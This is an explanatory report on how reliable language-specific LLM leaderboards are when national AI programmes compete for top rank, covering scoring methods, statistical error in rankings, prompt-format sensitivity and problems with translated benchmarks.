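# How reliable language-specific LLM leaderboards are when national programmes compete to top them

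## What language leaderboards are and why governments want to top them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. This allows it to answer questions, translate, summarise and hold a conversation. English dominates the text it learns from, so a model that does well in English may do noticeably worse in Arabic, Korean or Tamil. To measure the gap, researchers build benchmarks in those languages, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. The organisation that runs it, called the operator, chooses the tests and decides which models to admit.

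Leaderboards for single languages are fairly new. Before them, developers mostly tested their own models and published their own figures, which outsiders could neither compare nor check. By January 2025, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted multiple-choice leaderboards for sixteen languages, including Icelandic and Malay, according to *The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2* (Hugging Face, 2025). The Arabic leaderboard had by then received more than 700 models from over 180 organisations.

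Governments care about language leaderboards because several now run national programmes, which are state-funded or state-backed efforts to build language models for a country or its languages. These programmes have to show results for their funding, and first place on a public leaderboard is easy to explain to a minister or a newspaper. How much a ranking means depends on how the model got its score.

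### How a model gets its score

Most language benchmarks consist largely of multiple-choice questions. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so the scoring program gives it a question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:", then reads off the probability of each letter. If the model gives A 0.20, B 0.45, C 0.25 and D 0.10, the program takes B as the answer and awards one point if B matches the answer key. The final score is the share of questions answered correctly. Blind guessing among four options earns about 25%.

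A second method ignores the letters and asks how probable the model finds the full text of each option. The program adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log P(option | question) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens of the option)

Longer answer options contain more tokens and so tend to get lower total log-probabilities, which is why many evaluation programs divide the total by length. Scoring the text of each option can give a different result from scoring its letter, even for the same model. A weak model may assign a higher probability to the correct text than to the wrong ones and still fail to connect that text with its letter.

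Small details in how a test is scored can change a leaderboard's rankings. Hugging Face describes a silent bug in AlGhafa, one of the main tests on the Arabic leaderboard. The program checked the text of the answer choices instead of their position in the list. Some models' scores dropped by up to 20 points. The bug mostly affected small and weak models, and strong models' scores hardly changed.

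Other choices are matters of judgement on which operators can reasonably differ. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025), a separate Arabic leaderboard, labelled the options with Arabic letters, gave the models no worked examples before each question and drew at most 1,000 random questions from each subset of a benchmark. Companies that sell access to a model also often withhold its probabilities, in which case the operator has to let the model write a reply and search it for the letter of an option.

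Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but they only show whether a model can recognise a correct answer. Testing whether it can write one requires grading free text. Older methods count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a good answer in different words scores badly. Many operators now use a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. ALRAGE, a set of questions on passages from 40 Arabic books, uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to compare each answer with a reference answer and mark it from 0 to 10. The program then rescales the mark to between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 40 Arabic benchmarks (Alzubaidi, Alsuwaidi and colleagues, 2025), reports that on one large Arabic test suite a model judge's marks correlated with human marks at between 0.82 and 0.98, more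 strongly than the word-counting measures did.

The last step turns many scores into one, usually by taking the mean. This sounds neutral, but somebody has to decide what counts as one item. The second version of the Arabic leaderboard draws on eight benchmarks. Two of them are large sets of exam-style questions that divide into 40 and 57 subject tasks, and the other six come to about 12 tasks between them. If the operator averages the eight benchmark scores, the two exam sets make up a quarter of the result. If it averages all 109 tasks, they make up 89%. The effect on two invented models looks like this:

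| | Two exam sets | Six other benchmarks | Mean over 8 benchmarks | Mean over 109 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 65.0 | 77.8 |
| Model B | 74 | 70 | 71.0 | 73.6 |

Model B wins under the first rule and Model A under the second, and neither model has changed a single answer.

### Reliability and validity

A leaderboard can fall short on reliability or validity, two concepts from testing theory. Reliability is the degree to which a ranking would stay the same if somebody repeated the measurement, for instance with a new set of similar questions. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people claim it measures.

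A ranking can be reliable without being valid. Suppose an operator wants to rank models by how well they write Korean, and tests them on 20,000 multiple-choice questions about world geography, set in Korean. The ranking is reliable because, with that many questions, the order will barely change between runs, even if the operator swaps in another 20,000. But a model can learn from English text that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, pick the right letter, and still write poor Korean. The ranking is therefore nearly useless as a measure of Korean writing, and adding more geography questions will not help. It may still be a good measure of the geographical knowledge that a user can reach through Korean. Validity depends on what the ranking is claimed to measure as well as on the test.

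A rough way to check a leaderboard is to see whether other tests of the same ability agree with it. Hugging Face compares the order of five models on three Arabic leaderboards: its own, one called AraGen that grades written answers, and one from the company Scale that relies on human preferences. Llama 3.3 70B, from the American company Meta, came first on two of them and third on Scale's. Hugging Face saw a notable correlation between the rankings. But five models are too few to settle much, and the leader was among the models that changed position, which matters when people quote first place.

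### The national programmes

The United Arab Emirates backs two families of models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the applied research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council, makes Falcon. In October 2026, *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced the latest Falcon model, which is for the Emirati dialect. Inception, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, develops Jais with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM began at the kingdom's data and AI authority and has since passed to Humain, a company owned by the sovereign wealth fund. Qatar's Fanar comes from the Qatar Computing Research Institute.

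Under the IndiaAI Mission, India's government has selected 20 proposals for home-grown models and sanctioned more than 9.3 million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train them, according to Deccan Chronicle. The newest result is Chariot-1, which the electronics and IT ministry launched on November 26, 2026. Its developer was among the first four teams the mission selected.

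Japan's economy ministry runs GENIAC, which subsidises computing for companies and research groups that train models. LLM-jp, a Japanese research consortium around the National Institute of Informatics, builds open models. AI Singapore, a government-funded body, develops SEA-LION, which covers the languages of Southeast Asia. South Korea is running an elimination contest in which three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. The science ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate programme for more advanced models, worth 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), should start a month later.

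### What a high rank brings

Publicity is the best-documented reward. In January 2026 TII announced a new model, Falcon-H1 Arabic, as "the highest-performing system on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard", according to Bernama's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026). In the same announcement, TII also called it the leading Arabic AI model available. The largest version, with 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), scored 75.36%. It outscored models from Meta and Alibaba about twice its size, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size*, which TII reprinted on its own website.

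In Khaleej Times, a first place on one leaderboard became the broader claim that the system "understands Arabic better than any other model on global benchmarks". Middle East AI News' *TII announces new Arabic AI model family* shows that TII made the comparison with larger models itself, using the leaderboard's tests. TII, a state-backed developer, was also quoting its place on a leaderboard that it had helped to launch in 2024. It sponsored the hardware behind the second version too, though none of this means that the score is wrong.

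The same thing had happened in 2025, when TII presented an earlier model, Falcon Arabic. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, said he was proud that the Arab world's best-performing language model "was built in the UAE", and Inc. Arabia supported the claim with results from the same leaderboard. Rank is also used as a general credential, as in a joint announcement published by Amazon (2025) that introduces TII as the creator of the "globally ranked" Falcon series.

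Computing power is a more tangible prize, and South Korea is the clearest case. Benchmark results made up 40 of the 100 points in its August 2026 round. Each surviving team gets GPUs that would cost about 40 billion won to rent for six months, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026).

The link to rank is much weaker for funding and procurement. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that India's government plans to take a stake of 1–2% in the start-up Sarvam in connection with subsidised computing. Sarvam got its support because it was selected for the IndiaAI Mission, and there is no sign that a leaderboard place decided the selection. Abu Dhabi's platform for government services has adopted Falcon models. In its announcement, the emirate's Department of Government Enablement praised Falcon as home-made technology but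 did not tie the decision to a ranking. A good rank may well have helped in both cases, but that is a guess.

Some programmes also promote their models on other grounds. When Chariot-1 launched, the main figures its developers gave were about efficiency, including that their way of encoding Indian scripts needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

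### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in a paper on the money supply that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. People have since applied this idea, known as Goodhart's law, to schools, hospitals and police forces, usually in the simpler form that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure.

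A score on an Arabic benchmark is informative as long as the main way to raise it is to build a model that is better at Arabic. Once chips or prestige depend on the score, developers start to look for easier ways to raise it. They can train on material that resembles the test, or enter many versions of a model and publish the best result. Scores then rise faster than ability. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a team with a deadline and a fixed budget will sensibly spend its last month on the tasks that count towards the score and give other tasks less attention.

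When every team trains for a leaderboard's test, the scores become less valid as a measure of ability. The ranking may still be just as reliable, because repeated tests can produce the same order each time, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the scores are valid.

The worry has already come up in the Korean debate. Lee Seung-hyun, who teaches at Gachon University, proposed using external global indices only as a pass mark or with a weight of 20–30%. Lee argued that with any higher weight, the national budget ends up optimised towards a foreign leaderboard (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). The index Lee had in mind carried 25 of the 100 points in the August round, which is within that limit.

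## How much of a ranking is chance

Part of a leaderboard's order is luck, even when no prize is at stake. A test contains a few hundred or a few thousand of the many questions its writers could have chosen, and a different selection would have raised some models' scores and lowered others'. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to estimate the size of this effect for language models. The method treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, which is only roughly true of real tests, and estimates how much a score would typically change with another draw.

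### The error in one score

Suppose a model would answer a share p of the whole pool correctly. On a single question it earns 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and the variance of such a score is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the measured score and p:

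SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of draws, the measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of p.

*ABBL*, an Arabic benchmark from the company SILMA.AI, has 470 questions. If a model gets 80% right on a test of that size, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 470) = 0.018, or 1.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 76.4% to 83.6%. ABBL gives partial marks, so its real error is probably a bit smaller. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

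Scores for single skills are much less reliable than the total because each is based on only a fraction of the questions. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a planned translation leaderboard for two Namibian languages. Its hidden test set will have 180 items, with about nine for each linguistic phenomenon, and the paper says the nine-item scores can help interpret results but cannot support a ranking.

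The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and many are not. A reading test may have five questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller corrected for this in results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error tripled. On MGSM, which has the same 250 maths problems in several languages, for 2,500 questions in all, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which makes the test about as precise as one with 700 independent questions.

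Scores also vary by chance because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next time. An operator can reduce this variation by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, a 198-question test can reliably detect a gap of 13.2 points between two models if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. After that, extra answers help very little, and the operator needs more questions to detect smaller gaps.

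### Comparing two models

A common way to compare two models is to check whether their intervals overlap. This is too cautious when both models took the same test, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them much as it was. It is better to compare the models question by question. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, and g the gap between their scores. Then:

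SE of the gap = √((d − g²) / n)

Say the models disagree on 20% of questions in this sense and Model A is truly 2 points better, so A alone is right on 11% and B alone on 9%. For the gap to equal 1.96 standard errors, the test needs

n = 1.96² × (0.20 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 1,900 questions.

Even then, the comparison would miss the gap about half the time, because chance makes the measured gap fall below 2 points as often as above it. Detecting the gap 80% of the time requires replacing 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the number of questions needed to about 3,900. On a 470-question test, the worse model would score higher about one time in six.

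Miller calculates that a similar case with a 3-point gap requires 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. That is a sensible minimum, but the top models on a leaderboard often differ by less than 3 points.

| Questions | 95% interval around a score of 80% | Smallest gap that reaches 1.96 standard errors, with 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | ± 5.8 points | 6.5 points |
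| 470 | ± 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | ± 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 2,048 | ± 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 14,042 | ± 0.7 | 0.7 |

The 20% figure matters a lot, and it is far too high for some pairs of models. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compared Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on 546 descriptions of symptoms in Bangla. Gemini alone was right on 17 of them and Grok alone on 6, so they disagreed on only 4%. McNemar's test, a standard check, uses only these disagreements and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. That probability, the p-value, is 0.035 here, so Gemini's 2-point lead would count as real by the usual threshold of 0.05.

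But this was one of four pairs in the study, and testing more pairs makes it more likely that one crosses the threshold by luck. After a correction for this, the p-value was 0.104 and the lead was no longer statistically significant. The problem is worse on a leaderboard, where ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still look significantly different at the 0.05 level.

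Tests of ordinary size tend to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but not models with similar scores. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), most pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain, but models with nearly equal scores did not. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on 500 user requests, and none of the ten pairwise differences among the top five was statistically significant.

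Small gaps between languages are also hard to distinguish from chance. The puzzle benchmark *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on 900 matched pairs of puzzles in English and Korean. GPT-5.5 scored 1.7 points higher in English (p = 0.08) and Gemini 3.1 scored 2.4 points higher (p = 0.04, uncorrected), so 900 pairs were barely enough to detect gaps of about 2 points.

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested ten models from different countries in six languages. The models averaged 77.3% in their home language and 65.0% in the others. There were only ten home scores and they varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.108). The questions were also not equally hard in every language. A home advantage may well exist, but this comparison can't establish it.

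### Variation that more questions do not remove

A longer test reduces the chance error that comes from which questions were selected, but not the effect of the operator's choices of prompt, answer order, scoring rule and software. Those choices can help one model and hurt another on every question.

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, mainly on MMLU, a set of 14,042 English exam questions. The researchers worked at Saudi Arabia's National Center for AI, part of the authority where the ALLaM model began. With so many questions, the standard error of a score is at most 0.4 points. Yet when they changed the format in ways that should not matter, some models moved by up to eight places in the ranking.

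The team shuffled the answer options on three subjects where it had checked that no option referred to another by its letter, and five of the 11 models changed place. In a separate test, it replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols. It also compared scoring by letter with two ways of scoring the text of each option, one that shows the model the full list of options and one, called cloze scoring, that doesn't. Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, fell from third place to seventh or eighth when the team used rare symbols or cloze scoring.

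The reason became clearer when the team put every correct answer in the same position. Llama 2 7B, which normally scored 41.8%, got 66.4% when the answer was always A and 23.4% when it was always D. The model tended to pick A regardless of the question, so part of its ordinary score depended on how often A was right. With every answer at A, 15 of the 55 pairs of models swapped order, and Llama 2 7B rose from last to first. No operator would publish such a test, but a model's preference for one letter also biases its score on ordinary tests, to a lesser degree.

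Removing the subject name from the prompt, or ending it with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", barely changed the ranking. The top two models also kept their places when the options were reordered. The models tested were from 2023 and mostly small. The team recommended scoring the text of the options while showing the full list, though it found that this reduces the problem without solving it.

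Newer models' scores and ranks still depend on how the test is set up. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 models the same 3,679 English questions under 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method, using only choices found in published evaluations. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89%. Four models came first under at least one combination, including one that ranked 11th in the reference set-up.

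Although four models came first at least once, two of them took 24 of the 26 first places, usually by around a hundred questions or more. The other two each won once, by one question and by three. Scoring method had the largest effect. On average, models got only 31% of questions right under every scoring method, compared with 60% under every option order. However, the set-ups that scored probabilities also hid the options from the model, so some of the difference probably comes from seeing the options, which makes many exam questions easier.

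Both experiments used English questions. The best recent figures on other languages come from *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which had models grade answers in seven languages using three versions of the instructions. It measured their accuracy by F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Average F1 differed between the best and worst wording by 1.0 to 1.5 points in English, Spanish and Norwegian, by 1.8 to 3.0 in Yoruba, Hindi and French, and by 4.2 in Urdu. The strongest graders varied by less than a point on average. This evidence is indirect, because grading is a different task from answering exam questions, but it suggests that a prompt's wording may matter more in languages that models handle less well than English.

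Researchers have begun adding such checks to language-specific tests. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) added answer shuffling to its evaluation of Arabic models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) extended a Norwegian benchmark of 35 tasks so that almost all of its multiple-choice tasks can be run in three answer formats, most of them with four to six human-written prompts.

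Leaderboards usually use one format for every model. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports, for example, that the Arabic leaderboard QIMMA assigns prompts mainly by question type. This makes scores easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would change with a different prompt. A set-up can also be applied consistently and still contain an error, as with the AlGhafa scoring bug.

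There is no easy technical fix for models' sensitivity to answer order. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compared ways of reducing it and found that greater stability did not reliably bring higher accuracy. No method was best on cost, accuracy and stability together.

### How EuroEval measures uncertainty

EuroEval, formerly ScandEval, does more than most operators to account for chance. It covered 18 European languages by March 2026, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026). *Encoder vs Decoder* (Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp, 2024) describes the procedure for chatbots. EuroEval tests each model ten times on every dataset, each time with new, randomly chosen worked examples in the prompt. It also resamples the test set, a technique called bootstrapping. The program draws 2,048 items at random from a test set of 2,048, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some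 come up several times and more than a third don't come up at all. The leaderboard's score is the average of the ten runs, with a 95% interval.

EuroEval combines results across datasets using a rank score, where lower is better. The best model on a dataset gets 1. The program then tests whether the next model's ten scores are significantly worse. If they aren't, that model gets the same rank score. If they are, the program adds the gap between the two models, divided by the standard deviation of all the models' scores on that dataset. It repeats this down the list, then averages each model's rank scores across the datasets.

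A final score of 1.16 therefore means roughly 0.16 standard deviations behind the best model. Nielsen presented a list of Danish results from 2024 in which an early GPT-4 scored 1.16, a Danish adaptation of Llama 3 70B 1.39 and Llama 3 70B 1.47. Developers also quote these scores. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) reports an average of 2.22 across European languages for its Polish model.

One weakness of the method is that all ten runs resample the same test set, so they are not independent measurements, and adding more runs can't show how a model would do on new questions. The Danish study *DaLA* (2025) raised the number of runs from 10 to 50 and reported an F1 of 79.1 ± 0.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on a test of grammatical judgement. For a model that gets 79% right on a test set of 2,048 sentences, the plain formula gives an interval of ± 1.8. F1 and accuracy are usually close on a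 task with two possible answers, so the published interval looks about half as wide as it should be. Qwen3-32B's lead over Qwen3-14B, which scored 74.7, holds up even with the wider interval, but a lead of 1 or 2 points might not.

Leaderboards can also show uncertainty in the rank itself. Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, prints a "rank spread" next to each model's rank, which gives the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow.

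### The top ten on an African-language leaderboard

Sahara, a leaderboard for African languages from the UBC NLP group at the University of British Columbia, ranks models by their average score across four groups of tasks. The table lists its top ten as of March 2026 and estimates, from scores alone, how many questions it would take for each model's lead over the next to reach 1.96 standard errors. The estimate assumes that the two models disagree on 20% of questions and treats every answer as simply right or wrong.

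| Place | Model | Score | Lead over next place | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.67 | 3.82 | 520 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.85 | 1.82 | 2,300 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 50.03 | 1.70 | 2,700 |
| 4 | GPT-5.1 | 48.33 | 7.51 | 130 |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.82 | 0.21 | 174,000 |
| 6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.61 | 3.50 | 620 |
| 7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.11 | 1.07 | 6,700 |
| 8 | GPT-4.1 | 36.04 | 6.11 | 200 |
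| 9 | Command A | 29.93 | 0.74 | 14,000 |
| 10 | Llama 4 Scout | 29.19 | – | – |

A test of 1,000 questions would separate first place from second, fourth from fifth, sixth from seventh, and eighth from ninth. It could also separate second from fourth, but not third from either of them. A test of 3,000 questions would separate all of the top four. It still would not separate seventh from eighth or ninth from tenth, and no realistic test would separate fifth from sixth.

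These numbers are probably too low. Models that get only 30–50% of questions right tend to disagree on more than 20% of them, and the number of questions needed rises roughly in proportion to the disagreement. Weighting the four groups equally can also waste questions. If three groups had 5,000 questions each and the fourth had 200, the average would be about as precise as a test of 2,900 questions, even though the models had answered 15,200.

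The two models nearly tied for fifth place also have very different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4 trails Gemini 2.5 Flash 60.5 to 72.4 in one group of tasks and leads 44.9 to 34.9 in another. Those differences are much too large to come from a few lucky answers, and a slight change in how the operator weights the groups would swap the two models' places.

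## Translated test sets

Chance and set-up can distort a ranking in any language. Benchmarks in languages other than English often have the further problem of being translated from English. Translation is popular because it is fast and cheap, and the original answer key can be reused. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, reviewed 2,024 papers and found that 61.4% of the benchmarks used no translation. The rest include some of the tests that leaderboards have relied on most. South Korea's Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard used the same line-up of tests as an English leaderboard to allow direct comparison, according to *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard* (2024). Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2*, later conceded that translated tests may miss the intricacies of Korean.

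### What can go wrong

Translating a question can change its right answer or its difficulty. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of English reasoning tasks, includes questions about adjective order, such as whether "big old red car" or "red old big car" is correct. Korean has no direct equivalent of this rule, so both phrases can be acceptable in a literal translation even though the answer key marks one wrong. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), a paper on speech tests, replaced these questions with new ones about Korean particles and endings.

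A translated question can also be worded unnaturally even when its correct answer stays the same. ARC, an English set of school science questions, contains the line "Which of the 27 following is the best use of a robot?", and a literal translation keeps the stray number. According to its website, Seoul National University's experts deleted the 27 when they adapted ARC for Korean, and standardised how the questions end, with phrases such as 무엇인가요? ("what is it?"). A clumsy translation partly tests how well a model copes with clumsy Korean, and it might favour models trained on a lot of translated text.

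Finally, even a perfectly translated question can be about the wrong country. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) points out that MMLU, the English exam set, has questions that ask the model to judge behaviour by "moral standards in the US". These questions are still about American norms when translated flawlessly into Arabic. Better translation can't fix this, so the operator has to drop the questions or write different ones.

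Some translation errors are easy to count. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) checked EU20, a set of five English benchmarks translated with DeepL into 20 European languages. The answer keys still pointed to the right options. But in HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, 327 of 10,042 questions had an empty answer option in at least one language. An empty option can distort results when a program scores the text of the options, because it has no tokens and its log-probabilities therefore add up to zero, which is higher than any real text can get. However, only about 0.5% of the translated HellaSwag questions are affected, so in a typical language these errors can change a score by about half a point at most.

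Mistranslations are more common and harder to count. Thellmann and colleagues used an automatic measure that rates translations from 0 to 1. Depending on the language, the median rating was 0.97–0.98 for ARC, 0.83–0.94 for MMLU and only 0.42–0.65 for HellaSwag. The measure tends to rate long texts lower, and HellaSwag's are the longest, so the real difference in quality may be smaller. When a language model marked individual errors in a separate check, HellaSwag was again the worst and ARC was comparatively clean.

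Translation is especially likely to damage questions about local institutions. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of questions with images, also tested its Korea-specific questions in English translation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 38 questions right only in Korean and 2 right only in English. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100 million tries. The researchers suggest that translation disrupted legal, administrative and technical terms, as well as the link between the question and the Korean text in the image. There is no reason to expect American legal terms to translate much better into Korean.

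### The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard

The first version of the Arabic leaderboard that TII often quotes went online in May 2024 with a lot of translated material. According to TII's *Introducing the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard* (2024), the 14 benchmarks included translations of MMLU and of EXAMS, a set of school exam questions, which together supplied more than 50 datasets. TII's own benchmark, AlGhafa, added 11 Arabic datasets and 11 translations of English ones. Another 58 datasets came from ACVA, a test of Arab culture and values written originally in Arabic.

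In February 2025 the operators replaced much of this test set. Researchers and developers had asked for more tasks specific to Arabic, more openness about how the tests were made, and better coverage of dialects and practical uses. Hugging Face acknowledged that many tasks were translated directly from English, which often introduced mismatches of language and context and overlooked the complexity of Arabic grammar. Some tests had also become too easy, with models getting near-perfect scores. The scoring bug in AlGhafa was another reason for the revision.

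The operators removed the machine-translated tasks, including the translated half of AlGhafa, and the tests that had become too easy. Tests written in the original language can also become too easy. Hugging Face found that scores on ACVA, which was written in Arabic, had saturated, or clustered near the maximum. The same has happened with Korean tests. *KAIO* (2025) reports that leading models scored above 80% on the translated Ko-HellaSwag within about 25 weeks of its release, and on KMMLU-Pro, which uses Korean licensing exams, in roughly three months.

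The new version of the leaderboard still has some translated tests, including a human translation of MMLU that Inception prepared as part of its Jais project. It kept two Arabic versions of Belebele, a reading test that Meta wrote in English and had people translate. It also kept EXAMS, although in 2024 TII had described the leaderboard's version of that test as translated.

The other additions were a native Arabic counterpart to MMLU with almost 15,000 questions from school exams, the Arabic grammar test MadinahQA, the safety test AraTrust, and ALRAGE. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated ALRAGE's questions from Arabic books, and native speakers checked them. Alzubaidi and colleagues warn that generated questions can carry the biases of the model that produced them.

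The translated MMLU makes up one eighth of the final result if the operator averages benchmarks, and 52% if the operator averages tasks.

To give more organisations a turn, the revision also limited each one to five submissions a week, which still allows 260 a year.

The top places also changed. Llama 3.3 70B took the lead from calme-2.1-qwen2.5-72b, a modified version of an Alibaba model. Among models without chat training, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B overtook its successor, Qwen2.5-72B. A 30-billion-parameter Jais model also scored higher than a 70-billion-parameter one, which Hugging Face notes as an exception to the usual pattern of larger models scoring higher.

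The native questions may not account for all of this, because the operators changed several things at once. They replaced tasks, fixed the bug and began to use each model's own chat format. They also compared only 80 models, far fewer than in the first version, and a few of the 80 were new. Hugging Face cites both the new tasks and the different pool of models as reasons. Isolating the effect of translation would require ranking the same models on the same leaderboard with and without its translated tests.

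### How much of MMLU is about America

Singh and colleagues measured how much a translated MMLU depends on foreign knowledge. They drew 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects and had 200 annotators mark the ones that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three annotators reviewed each question, and a label counted if at least half of them chose it. Of the 2,850 questions, 792 (28%) were culturally dependent.

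| Subject group | Questions checked | Culturally dependent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology and maths | 950 | 23 | 2% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |

Most of the required knowledge is Western. North America accounts for 64.5% of the regional labels and Europe for 20.4%. Western culture accounts for 86.5% of the cultural labels and the Middle East for only 2.7%. About three quarters of the questions on Western culture are about the United States.

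If the Arabic leaderboard's translated MMLU has the same mix, culturally dependent questions make up about 3.5% of the final score when the operator averages benchmarks and about 15% when it averages tasks. At 15%, a model could lose several places for knowing too little American history, and its developer could regain them by training it on more, which would do little for Arabic-speaking users.

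Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample and on each part of it. The ranking on the culturally dependent questions differed from the overall ranking by 5.7 rank changes on average, compared with 3.4 for the other questions. This gap overstates the effect of culture. The other questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them will naturally resemble the overall one. Chance also has more influence on the culturally dependent ranking, because it is based on only 792 questions. Most of those questions come from the humanities and social sciences, so some models may have moved because they are better or worse at those subjects.

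The project also produced an improved translation, Global-MMLU, which covers 42 languages including English. Singh and colleagues began with Google Translate and paid professionals to correct the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions. The professionals changed 38.5% of the questions they reviewed, but many of these edits only improved the style, so the share with a wrong or misleading translation was probably much lower.

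### Agreement with human votes

A translated test could contain all these faults and still rank models in a sensible order. Wu and colleagues looked into this by comparing benchmark rankings of 30 models with their rankings on Arena, the site where users vote on answers, as of December 2024. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0 and exactly reversed ones give −1.

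| Benchmark | Chinese | French, German, Spanish and Russian |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths), translated | 0.86 | 0.71–0.85 |
| ARC (science), translated | 0.82 | 0.74–0.80 |
| HellaSwag, translated | – | 0.68–0.81 |
| CMMLU, from Chinese exams | 0.68 | – |
| Global-MMLU | 0.49 | 0.33–0.42 |
| MMLU, machine-translated | 0.47 | 0.30–0.40 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that localised tests are crucial, because the Chinese exams in CMMLU agreed with the votes much better than either translation of MMLU did. For MMLU, the subject matter seems to be a bigger problem than translation quality. Human translation improved the correlation by less than 0.03 in every language, while switching to Chinese exam questions improved it by about 0.2.

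But this comparison covers one language and 30 models. The 95% intervals are about 0.42 to 0.84 for the correlation of 0.68 and about 0.14 to 0.71 for the correlation of 0.47. The same models took both tests, so the gap between the two correlations may be more certain than these intervals suggest, depending on how closely the tests agree. CMMLU's questions also differ from MMLU's in more than their country of origin, and the votes come from visitors to a single website.

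The table doesn't support a general rule against translation either. Three translated tests matched the votes at least as well as the Chinese exams did. One was HellaSwag, which had the worst translations in EU20. The two studies used different translations of it, but a test can evidently rank models reasonably well despite many badly worded questions.

### The Korean Benchmark Suite

*Constructing Korean Benchmark Suite for Reliable Evaluation of Foundation Models*, a paper from SNU, goes further than correcting translations and introduces a set of tests with 9,396 questions. Some of the tests are translations that experts reviewed and localised, some are new Korean tests, and the rest combine localised material with a redesign for Korean.

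SNU produced the first translations with DeepL. Experts then corrected mistakes and awkward phrases, replaced foreign names and units, and changed unfamiliar situations. Jessica became 지희 (Jihui), dollars became won, and a story about mowing lawns became one about shining shoes. A separate reviewer checked the whole set.

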